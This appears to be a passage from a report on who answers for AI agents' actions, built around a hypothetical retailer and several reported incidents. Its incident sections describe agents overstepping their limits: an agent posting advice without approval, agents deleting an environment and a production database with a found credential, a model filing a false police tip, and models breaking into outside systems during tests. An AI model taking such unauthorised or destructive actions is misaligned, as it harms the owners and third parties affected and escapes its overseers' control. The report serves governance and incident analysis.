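Only the extra row gives the whole plan an owner. It is also the quickest fix, and it would have let the director compare the £49,800 cost with cheaper options. However, the software must recognise that a task crosses use cases and show the director the plan before the first change. Reviewing every plan could also take too much of the director's time. If 40 managers each made two requests a day that crossed use cases, and the director spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take more than 13 hours a day. University of Washington's *RACI Instructions* (2024) lists this as a fault to look for, because a person who holds all the As can become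 a bottleneck. To avoid this, the director would need to see only the larger plans, such as those that cost more than £5,000 or change a shared setting, and let department heads approve the rest.

Assigning responsibility by type of action makes it easier to control total spending. The finance director would answer for both the refunds and the purchase order and could limit their combined amount, which neither use-case owner could do. The types also stay the same when the agent changes its plan. But the finance director may not know whether the customers wanted their money back, and nobody answers for the combination of spending, data sharing and new settings. The plan would also have four accountable people instead of three.

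Some recent charts list something other than tasks. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) uses scenarios as rows. One row could be "the agent pays more than expected", but someone has to think of each scenario first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) replaces a chart of twelve activities and seven roles with one that assigns seven control functions to four institutional layers. This chart is durable because these functions stay the same whatever the agent plans. At Brackwater, though, a chart of controls would show who maintains the £200 refund limit but not who answers for 300 refunds that each comply with it. A company would also have to name a person within each layer.

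Charting by system closes the gap around the data feed, because the supply systems team owns its settings whichever agent changes them. It is probably the best of the three repairs for technical changes, but it is the worst for business decisions, because the team that runs a system may have no say in them. The finance systems team, for example, keeps the payment system running but has no say in whether customers deserve a refund. The chart also depends on a complete list of systems with current owners, which large companies find hard to maintain.

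### Singapore's division of duties

IMDA divides responsibility by stage of work instead of by task. It offers this as an example that companies can adapt to their own structure.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision makers | Board members, senior executives, department leaders | Set goals for agents; define permitted use cases and limits on data; decide how to manage and escalate risks |
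| Product teams | Product managers, designers, engineers | Set the agent's requirements; build, test and monitor it; control how it is rolled out; teach people to use it responsibly |
| Cybersecurity teams | Security officers and specialists, penetration testers | Set minimum safeguards and secure templates; model threats; attack the system regularly to find weaknesses |
| Users | Anyone who uses the agent's output towards an organisational goal | Use it responsibly; attend training; follow policies; report problems promptly |

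The division has several strengths. It separates the people who choose where to use agents from those who build them. The security team sets minimum safeguards that product teams have to follow or adapt, and users have their own duties, including reporting problems. PwC Singapore, whose report-drafting agents follow mostly fixed steps, uses a similar split but adds a named use-case owner.

At Brackwater, all four groups could have done most of their duties and still left the £45,000 without an owner. The decision makers had permitted three use cases with limits. The product team had built an assistant that kept to those limits, and the security team had approved the connections. The deliveries manager, a user, had made an ordinary request. IMDA's illustration has no separate role for the person who approves a particular plan or the owner of a system that the plan changes.

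IMDA also warns in its framework that involving many parties can spread accountability thinly. *CAGE-1* (2026), a method for evaluating companies' agents, names eight parties among whom accountability can become unclear, including the model's provider, the agent's users and the company's risk staff.

IMDA recommends defining everyone's duties clearly, including outside suppliers' duties, and having staff who understand the technology well enough to update the arrangements as it changes. For suppliers, this means contract terms on security, performance and data protection. If a supplier won't agree to enough of them, the company should reconsider whether the agent still fits its tolerance for risk. This is sensible, but it depends on updating the duties quickly, and Brackwater's assistant can produce a new combination of actions several times a day.

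### Process owners, builders and project managers

Some companies already give one person or team a wider remit than a single use case.

An end-to-end process owner is responsible for a whole chain of work across departments. Brackwater could appoint one for everything between a customer's order and its delivery, including stock, late parcels and refunds. Nearly all of the coffee machine plan would then fall under one person, who would know the customers' interests as well as the cost. This suits the late-delivery request better than having the original three owners. It would help less with a request that combined deliveries with, say, recruitment. The process owner would also need real authority over the departments involved.

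*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about agents in small and medium-sized companies, recommends a more conventional arrangement. An agent may check an invoice or draft a reply to a customer, but finance owns the booking and payment, and the service department owns the customer relationship. This keeps each decision with people who understand it, but it recreates Brackwater's problem when an agent's work crosses departments. The paper also warns companies not to use employees as "liability buffers" for badly designed systems, which is a good reason not to mark the deliveries manager as accountable after the money has gone.

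In many software companies, the team that builds a program also runs it and responds when it fails. If Brackwater's in-house team did this for the assistant, it would receive the alerts and could stop the assistant without finding someone else first. The team would also have a reason to build in limits and clear logs, because its members would have to handle failures at night. But they would have no better basis than the finance systems team for deciding who deserves a refund. They could own the assistant's reliability and its off switch, while a business manager owned the spending.

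Giving each project a single decision-maker is the oldest of these practices. *Project management through the 1950s* says that Bechtel, an American construction company, began using the title "project manager" in its international work in the 1950s, to give one person undivided responsibility for a job. *Project management in industry* says the project manager is often viewed as the company's "general manager" for that project. Brackwater could treat the late deliveries as a small project, put the deliveries manager in charge and set a budget of £5,000. The manager would then have accountability and authority, and the assistant would have to ask for more money before paying the 34th refund.

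This is the closest match to an agent's work, because ownership begins and ends with the task, but it also takes the most work to set up. A construction project lasts months or years, so spending a few days agreeing on its budget and authority adds little to the total time. An agent's task may take five minutes, so Brackwater would need standard terms that managers could apply quickly, and would have to reserve individual terms for expensive or unusual requests.

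### What research on software ownership found

Researchers have studied ownership of software for much longer than ownership of agents. The best-known study, *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011), examined whether components of Windows Vista and Windows 7 had fewer faults when a few developers did most of the work on them.

Each component was a compiled file. A developer's share of it was their number of file changes divided by everyone's. Anyone with 5 per cent or less was a minor contributor. For example, a developer who changed three files in one batch and five in another would have made eight changes. If all the developers together had made 200, that person's share would be 4 per cent, making them a minor contributor.

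The table gives some of the correlations that Wilson (2011) reported in the review of the same name. A correlation of 1 means that components with more of the measure always had more failures, 0 means no such pattern, and −1 means the reverse.

| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
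| Share of the largest contributor | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Size of the component | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Components with more minor contributors failed more often, even after Bird and colleagues accounted for other known influences on quality. The post-release figures for Windows 7 are weak, partly because many components had no reported failures at the time. The correlation also can't show that minor contributors caused the faults, because a troublesome component may attract more people to fix it.

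Other results are mixed. An earlier report by the same researchers, *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), found that the strength of the link varied among Windows Vista, the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, by Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, repeated the Windows study on seven open-source Java systems. In the best of its four set-ups, fewer than half of the systems showed a correlation of at least 0.5, and size predicted faults better than ownership did. When the study measured individual files instead of groups of files, no ownership measure reached a correlation of 0.5 in any system. *Code Ownership and Software Quality* then examined four major Microsoft products by file and directory and confirmed the original finding. The link therefore looks fairly dependable at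 Microsoft, but less so for software that volunteers and several companies write together.

These studies measured who changed the code, not who formally answered for it, so they don't show that filling in the A on a chart prevents mistakes. They are more relevant to changes like the one to the data feed. The assistant changed that application once and had no experience with it, much like a minor contributor. Bird and colleagues recommend that such contributors discuss changes with an experienced developer and that reviewers examine their work more closely. For Brackwater, that would mean involving the supply systems team.

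Keeping owners' names current is a separate problem. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes its scale at Facebook, which had many millions of files under version control, millions of database tables and a few hundred types of asset. An owner could be an individual, a team or an on-call rotation, a group whose members take turns responding to problems. Among roughly 100,000 scheduled data-processing jobs, Facebook recorded about 10,000 changes of owner in four months, though some of these came from a campaign to improve the records.

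Facebook built a system called Ownesty to suggest better owners. It collects signs of who works with an asset, such as logs from database tools, and learns from people's past decisions to accept or reject suggested owners. It then ranks the plausible candidates, usually between three and 100, and people can confirm or reject the result. The model has to be simple enough for people to understand why it suggested someone. Ahlgren and colleagues give no accuracy figures, and they acknowledge that some assets have no good candidate because the most suitable person has just left. They also note that one asset can need different owners for different purposes, such as reviewing changes and responding to incidents.

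Brackwater still has to check its owners, though it is small enough to do so by hand. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an agent stores the instruction it received but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on. Activity logs may also become a poorer guide to ownership. If the assistant makes most of the changes to the data feed, readers won't be able to tell from the logs which person understands the feed.

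### What practitioners say about owners and stopping agents

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts at companies expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives who help make decisions about AI governance. The interviewees worried about agents that give themselves new tasks indefinitely, with no clear human owner able to stop them. One asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Some companies had thousands of agents, many built by employees without technical training.

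Nearly all the interviewees wanted an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. They also wanted a card for each agent listing its owner, its developer, its level of autonomy and the tools and agents it connects to, and a map of these connections. At Brackwater, such a map would have shown that the assistant linked the refund, purchasing and IT tools. But it would have shown only that the coffee machine plan was possible, and someone would still have had to decide who owned the combination.

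In the survey, 80.2 per cent of executives rated automatic safeguards that block policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76.1 per cent said the same of audit trails. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, 40 per cent chose "highly critical", a narrower category, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the other two. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they thank the company's experts for informing the findings. Ten interviews can identify worries in this field but can't establish how common they are. The agent card is a prototype, and the paper reports no test of whether it helps anyone find an owner faster.

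The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, also published several surveys in 2026. Companies that sell security or identity products paid for each of them:

- Strata Identity sponsored Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026), in which ownership of agents was split among security (39 per cent), IT (32 per cent) and AI functions (13 per cent). Only 28 per cent could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.
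- Aembit sponsored a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* also describes as finding fragmented ownership. In that survey, 68 per cent could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026).
- Token Security sponsored a survey of 418 professionals, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Besides the 82 per cent in the title, Cloud Security Alliance reports that only 21 per cent had a formal process for retiring agents.
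- Oasis Security sponsored Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks via NHI* (2026), which found that 78 per cent of organisations had no documented, formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities.

The surveys' sponsors benefit when companies feel unprepared, and the people who respond may be unusually concerned about security, so *Who Can Say No?* treats the 82 per cent figure as rough. The surveys are better evidence of the general pattern, because they covered different groups and repeatedly found incomplete records and divided ownership.

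A poll by ISACA (2026), an international association for IT audit and security professionals, received more than 3,400 responses. Asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28 per cent named the board or executives, 18 per cent the head of information or technology, and 13 per cent the head of information security. Another 20 per cent didn't know. The question covered all AI systems, so uncertainty about agents may be greater. Those named also hold senior roles and would rarely know about a particular task. The poll had no product vendor as a named sponsor, although ISACA sells AI training and credentials.

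Of the respondents, 56 per cent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32 per cent thought they could do it within an hour. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals* (2026), which gives fuller results from the poll, 39 per cent did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. Only 12 per cent had one that they tested regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. Some respondents may work in other areas and have colleagues who know the answer. Brackwater could test its own response by starting a harmless task that uses all three sets of tools, asking each use-case owner to stop it, and timing how long they take.

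## Finding the responsible owner after an incident

In a test of the off switch, everyone knows which task is running and who started it. After a real incident, Brackwater might have to work both out from only an unexplained £45,000 in its payment records.

Attribution means working out which agent caused an outcome and which person or organisation authorised it. Causal attribution identifies the agent and the step that caused the outcome, using records of what each agent read, did and got back. Principal attribution identifies whoever the agent was acting for, using requests, approvals and credentials.

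Brackwater might know that the operations assistant paid the refunds but not who made the request, or know who made the request but not which agent paid a particular customer.

### Testing for a cause

A common test is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without a particular step. The test gives a clear answer for the goods that disappeared from Brackwater's website. The assistant changed one setting in the data feed, and without that change the goods would still be on sale.

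Responsibility for disclosing the 60 customers' addresses is harder to assign. The assistant had to read the addresses and then email them to the new supplier. If it had skipped either step, the addresses would have stayed inside the company, so each step seems to account for the whole disclosure and neither is decisive. An investigator who divided the blame this way would assign 100 per cent to each step, for a total of 200 per cent.

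The test is of little use for the refunds, because the harm lay in their total. Removing any one refund would have reduced the loss only from £45,000 to £44,850. The loss came from the model's choice to respond to late deliveries with refunds. It made that choice before the first payment, and the payment system had no way to record it.

Brackwater could learn more by running the task again with one thing changed. Suppose it repeats the manager's request 20 times in a copy of its systems, and the assistant changes the data feed in 16 of the runs. Staff then delete the old note about faulty returns from the assistant's memory and repeat the test, and the assistant changes the feed in only two of 20 runs. That drop is strong evidence that the note tends to lead to the change, though it can't show for certain what happened on the day. The company also needs the original model, instructions, memory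 and data for this test. If the supplier has since replaced the model, the company is testing a different agent.

### How investigators lose the trail

Records may be missing, or nobody may think to look at them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). But that review missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident dating from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million picked out by a first scan and found no other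 incident of similar severity.

Anthropic overlooked an incident for seven months even though it had the records the whole time. Brackwater has far fewer records, but its assistant leaves them in systems that belong to three teams, so an investigator would first have to find out which ones exist.

The same tests also left responsibility unclear. Anthropic ran them with a testing partner, Irregular, and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. According to Axios, a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment online. The transcripts can be used to identify the model and the run, but not to determine which company should have closed the connection.

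With a shared account, Brackwater can tell its agents' payments apart only by time, and that may not be precise enough. The assistant pays one refund a second, each for £150. If the payment system's clock can be up to two seconds ahead of or behind the assistant's, one entry in the payment log could match any of five refunds in the assistant's records. Recording the order number in both logs would solve this with little extra work.

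When an agent serves several people, an investigator may find more than one principal who could be behind an action. Suppose the marketing manager had asked the assistant to stop customer review scores from falling, a week before the late-delivery request. The assistant has both requests in its memory when it pays the refunds, and either could explain them. Neither manager mentioned refunds, and each can point to the other. Brackwater could make the assistant label every action with the request behind it, but the label would be the model's own account of its reasons, which may be wrong. If each request had a separate session with no shared memory, only one request could have led to the refunds.

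An investigation also gets harder when several organisations hold the evidence. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings for agents that interact: one organisation governs all of them, several organisations have agreed on common rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. Similar distinctions matter when an agent reaches someone else's system. Meta and Amazon could each investigate an incident using their own records, while PocketOS, a small software company, depended on its suppliers. The Philadelphia police had no arrangement with the company whose model contacted them, and didn't know there was anything to investigate.

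### Meta: an answer nobody had approved

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw an internal incident report. The answer was wrong, but an employee followed it, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

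Meta built the agent and owned the affected systems. It resolved the problem, but neither report identifies the team that did so or the credentials involved in the incident. The agent must have had permission to post, and the employee who followed its advice presumably used their own access to make the change.

Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, said publicly that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only replied to a question. The employee knew the reply came from a bot, because a footer labeled it as such and the employee acknowledged this in the thread. In Clayton's view, the engineer who acted on the advice could have avoided the incident by knowing better or checking further.

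That is a fair point about the last step, since a person can also give bad advice and whoever changes access to sensitive data should check the change first. But the exposure required both the post and the change, and Clayton's explanation mainly covers the change. The first engineer had asked for an analysis, and the agent turned it into public advice. The Verge notes that a person might have tested the answer further before sharing it, but it is unclear whether the engineer meant to post it anyway.

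Principal attribution therefore has different results for the two steps. The employee who followed the advice authorised the change, but nobody authorised the post. Responsibility for the post would fall to whoever let the agent publish without asking, probably the team that built or configured it. Clayton's statement doesn't mention that team.

### Amazon: two accounts of one interruption

Early in 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Amazon's own AI tools had contributed to disruptions at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. The main incident was an interruption in December 2025. Amazon published an unusually sharp reply the day after the story appeared. GeekWire summarises both the report and the reply.

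| Point | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent resolve a problem without intervening | User error, which could happen with any developer tool or with manual work |
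| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to an AWS system | A brief interruption to one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Other incidents | AI tools were involved in a second disruption | No second event affected AWS |

The affected service was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and the region was in mainland China. Amazon first called the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this incident had happened elsewhere within Amazon, so the dispute is about which part of the company it belonged to.

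Both accounts of the December incident could be true. The newspaper's sources described which software made the destructive change, while Amazon explained why the change was possible. Damage such as a deleted environment requires both a role with excessive permissions and a person or agent that uses them.

Amazon's comparison with manual work is right about the permissions, since an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same things, but it doesn't establish that an engineer would have chosen to. The company told The Stack that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action. Either someone approved the deletion or someone had changed that setting, and Amazon has not said which. Knowing this would show whether the engineer made a bad decision or was never asked to approve the deletion.

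"User error" also doesn't specify which user. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have set up the role, and whoever did could work on another team. At Brackwater, the equivalent would be blaming the deliveries manager because the security team had given the assistant too much access.

Both sides have a stake in how the incident is explained. Amazon sells Kiro to its cloud customers, so an incident caused by a careless employee hurts its business less than one caused by its product. The sources were anonymous, and one senior AWS employee clearly disapproved, calling the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Without the logs, outsiders can do little more than note that the two accounts are compatible.

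Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This could help whichever account is right, depending on what the peer reviews. As The Stack points out, Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague approves only the engineer's access, the engineer's agent could still delete an environment later without further review.

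### PocketOS: a domain token and a deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. One of its coding agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a coding tool. During a routine job in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, the agent found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

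*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how an agent found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane, the founder who wrote the account, had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent took nine seconds to delete the volume that held the live database and its backups.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates it "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday. The article also puts the deletion one day after a Railway announcement on 23 April, which agrees with Crane's post and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

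PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday evening, Railway restored the data within an hour from separate disaster backups, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*.

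Reports differ on how complete the recovery was, but a full recovery is better supported. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full" and reproduces a relieved message from Crane on 27 April. The Deep Dive describes a three-month gap that remained afterwards, but this was probably left over from the first restoration.

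Four things had to be true for the loss to happen as it did, and different parties controlled them:

- The agent chose a deletion that nobody had requested. Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the software around it, and PocketOS had added its own project rules.
- PocketOS kept the token in a file that the agent could read.
- The token gave access to the whole Railway account. PocketOS created it, using a process that Railway had designed.
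- Railway's programming interface deleted volumes immediately, whereas its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action.

Changing any one of these would have prevented the deletion or made it easy to reverse. Crane blames Cursor and Railway and had contacted lawyers by the time of the post. Hackread quotes Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, who asks why anyone gave an agent production credentials without a safety cut-off. Crane says nobody gave the agent those credentials, but leaving a token where an agent can find it has much the same effect.

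Abdelwahab accepts part of the criticism. Railway offers tokens limited to a workspace or a project, but its process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. The company extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and promised to review how users create tokens. Crane had complained that tokens could not be limited at all. That complaint is easier to reconcile with the existence of project tokens if one separates where a token works from what it allows. A project token limits where the holder can act, while Crane wanted a token that could only manage domains. Managing live domains probably requires access to the live project, so a project token might not have saved the database.

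Neither Tom's Hardware nor The Deep Dive found a public statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane argues that Cursor's advertised protections against destructive commands failed, but Cursor has not published an account of which protections were switched on or what they recorded.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken its rules. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as evidence. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises readers to be skeptical of details that come from the chatbot. A model writes such an explanation after the event, using the text in its context. It may describe the commands accurately, because they are in that text, and still give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original choice. Investigators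 should check the explanation against the logs, as they would any other statement.

An investigator who relied on the credential would have reached the wrong conclusion about the purpose of the call. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's system treated the call the same as a command from a person or a routine deployment program. The call carried a valid token from PocketOS's account, so PocketOS appeared to have asked Railway to delete PocketOS's database. Crane's post doesn't name the person who gave the agent its staging task, but that person hadn't asked for a deletion either.

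### Anthropic and OpenAI: incidents during tests

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

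The tip did little harm. Police later found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms. That was 81 days after the submission. Fortune doesn't say when Anthropic discovered the tip, so it isn't clear how much of that time went on finding it and how much on deciding to report it. Slow detection and slow reporting could cause the same delay, but they would need different remedies.

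Unlike the other incidents, this one involved no credential, because anyone can send a tip through the form. There was no token to trace, account to suspend or principal on record. The police had no way to tell the submission from a message sent by a member of the public. Better sign-in standards for agents would not have changed that unless the agent had also identified itself in the form.

Anthropic had supplied the model and set the task, so it was clearly the responsible organisation. Responsibility within the company is harder to assign, because somebody designed a test in which a model would act on random live pages, but nobody chose a police website. The designer is still the most sensible person to ask, since a large enough random selection of web pages will include forms that real people read and act on. Brackwater's deliveries manager had much less reason to expect that a request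 about complaints would lead to £45,000 of refunds.

Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic described this kind of behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorts the cases into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic attributes most cases to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. The Philadelphia tip doesn't obviously fit that description, because sending a form could count as carrying out an example task. If the instructions allowed it, the fault was mainly in the test. Anthropic has addressed both possibilities by changing the model's training and suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations.

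Anthropic limited the details it gave and did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency affected and briefed the White House. The Philadelphia police chose to speak publicly. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that they said technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, and that police officials met Anthropic representatives.

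In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated from outside and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 700 agents had joined the attack, so looking for a single responsible agent would have been pointless. Because all the agents belonged to OpenAI, deciding whom to hold accountable was much easier than explaining how the attack developed. California has since sued the company.

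### What public reports leave out

The four main incidents became public in different ways. Someone showed Meta's internal report to The Information, and four people talked to the Financial Times about Amazon. Crane wrote a long post, and Anthropic disclosed its own model's behaviour. None of these accounts appeared because a rule required a full public report. In two cases, the company responded only after journalists had the story.

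The statements from Meta, Amazon and Railway don't mention an approved use case or its owner, if there was one, and they don't include the original instructions to the agent or a full list of its permissions. Meta and Amazon presumably have more detail in their internal reviews. Amazon examines incidents through a process it calls Correction of Error, but The Stack found that only about one a year becomes a full public post-mortem.

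Companies also choose which cause to emphasise. Meta and Amazon each supplied the agent involved in their incident, and both drew attention to an employee's mistake. Crane, a customer, emphasised the failures of two suppliers. These accounts could all be true, because an incident can have several necessary causes and each company can emphasise one that someone else was responsible for.

Incident databases collect these accounts but can't supply details the accounts leave out. The AI Incident Database's entry on Meta, *Incident 1471*, is based on a single press report. The same database holds 25 reports on the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, so a researcher can cross-check that case far more thoroughly. The Meta entry lists the company as developer, deployer and injured party, and the agent as another developer and deployer, which is almost no help in finding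 the responsible team.

Errors can persist after the facts become clearer. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry written by AI, records significant data loss and a 30-hour outage but not the recovery. In Crane's post, 30 hours was how long PocketOS had so far waited for Railway to say whether recovery was possible. The outage had no such fixed length, since customers were already working from the old backup by then and the missing data came back later. The entry also lists real estate among the affected industries, although PocketOS mainly serves car rental companies. AI Incident Database's *Cursor*, the page for the coding tool, is more accurate, as it has the right date and mentions the recovery. But the database also stores the Cybersecurity News article with the wrong date, so a researcher who opens only that report will copy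 the mistake.

Press coverage favours famous companies and striking details, such as a database that vanished in nine seconds or a false murder tip, even one that a website had already marked as spam. Three of the four incidents involved companies that build AI agents, and the fourth involved a software firm. We can't tell from these cases whether hospitals, councils and ordinary retailers have fewer incidents because they use agents less, or have as many but attract less attention.

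Losses that are easy to miss are probably the largest omission from published incidents. Brackwater's refunds broke no limit, so the company might record the £45,000 as an expensive month for returns. Even if it found the cause, it would have little reason to tell anyone. Near misses, such as when an owner stopped an agent in time, are also hard to find, so published incidents are weak evidence of how often ownership works.

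These cases illustrate how responsibility can become unclear, but they can't provide a failure rate or show which way of assigning owners works best. The table lists what the published accounts establish about each case and the main question they leave unanswered.

| Question | Meta | Amazon | PocketOS | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the request? | An engineer, who wanted an analysis | Engineers, according to the Financial Times' sources | Someone at PocketOS, for a staging task | Anthropic, for a test |
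| Who supplied the agent? | Meta | Amazon | Cursor, with Anthropic's model | Anthropic |
| Whose credential was it? | Not stated | An engineer's role | PocketOS's, with access to its whole Railway account | None needed |
| Whose system did it affect? | Meta's | AWS's | PocketOS's, hosted by Railway | The Philadelphia police's |
| Who repaired it? | Meta, team not stated | AWS, team not stated | PocketOS in part, then Railway | No repair to the website; Anthropic changed its training and tests |
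| Who answered publicly? | A Meta spokesperson | Amazon | Crane and Railway | Anthropic and the police |
| What is still unclear? | Who let the agent post without approval | Who set up the role, and whether anyone approved the deletion | Which of Cursor's safeguards were on | When Anthropic found the tip |

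## Laws and rules tied to a stated purpose

Companies mostly decide for themselves how to name the owners of an agent's actions and investigate incidents, but some laws impose duties based on the purpose a company states for its software or data. When an agent starts serving a new purpose partway through a task, the company's legal duties can change without any use-case owner approving the change.

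Suppose Brackwater also has shops in Ireland, where managers use the operations assistant. European Union (EU) law applies there, and UK law applies to the rest of the business.

### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Others are because their intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which names particular uses in eight areas, including education, employment and essential services such as credit.

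An AI system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. According to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Brackwater is a deployer, and it is also a provider because its in-house team built the assistant.

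Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), intended purpose alone determines whether a system falls under Annex III. One listed purpose is enough, even if the system has many others. Having a person check the output doesn't take a system out of Annex III, although it may help a provider argue for an exemption. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains that a system can qualify for exemption if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment that a person carries out. A provider claiming an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. A system that profiles people can never be exempt.

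The table shows how some possible purposes of Brackwater's assistant would probably fare.

| Stated purpose | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund customers whose orders are late | No | Refunds are not on the list |
| Remove duplicate job applications | Probably not | This is a narrow procedural task that doesn't affect who gets the job |
| Decide which customers may pay in instalments | Probably | It assesses whether people can and will repay credit |
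| Rank drivers to help decide whose contracts to renew | Yes | It evaluates individual workers and influences a decision about them |

The assistant needs no new tool for the last purpose, ranking drivers, if Brackwater's order records name the driver of each delivery. Its permission to read orders is enough. Brackwater's forms cover one use at a time, but the Act classifies whole systems, so stating this purpose would make the assistant high-risk even when it was paying refunds.

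The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions cover them, but calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary". Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would classify several AI systems as one if they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. It would treat agents the same way if their linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. Brackwater therefore could not avoid the rules by having one agent collect delivery times, another calculate averages and a third sort the drivers. Its three internal reviews had no equivalent rule for combined systems.

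The rule still depends on somebody intending the high-risk purpose. Suppose the deliveries manager asks only for fewer complaints, and the assistant decides by itself to rank the drivers. Providers assess a system before putting it into service, and at that point nobody at Brackwater intended to rank drivers. Brackwater has arguably adopted that purpose if the manager later uses the ranking to choose whose contracts to renew, but it is much harder to say whose purpose the ranking serves if it only stays in the assistant's memory and influences later plans.

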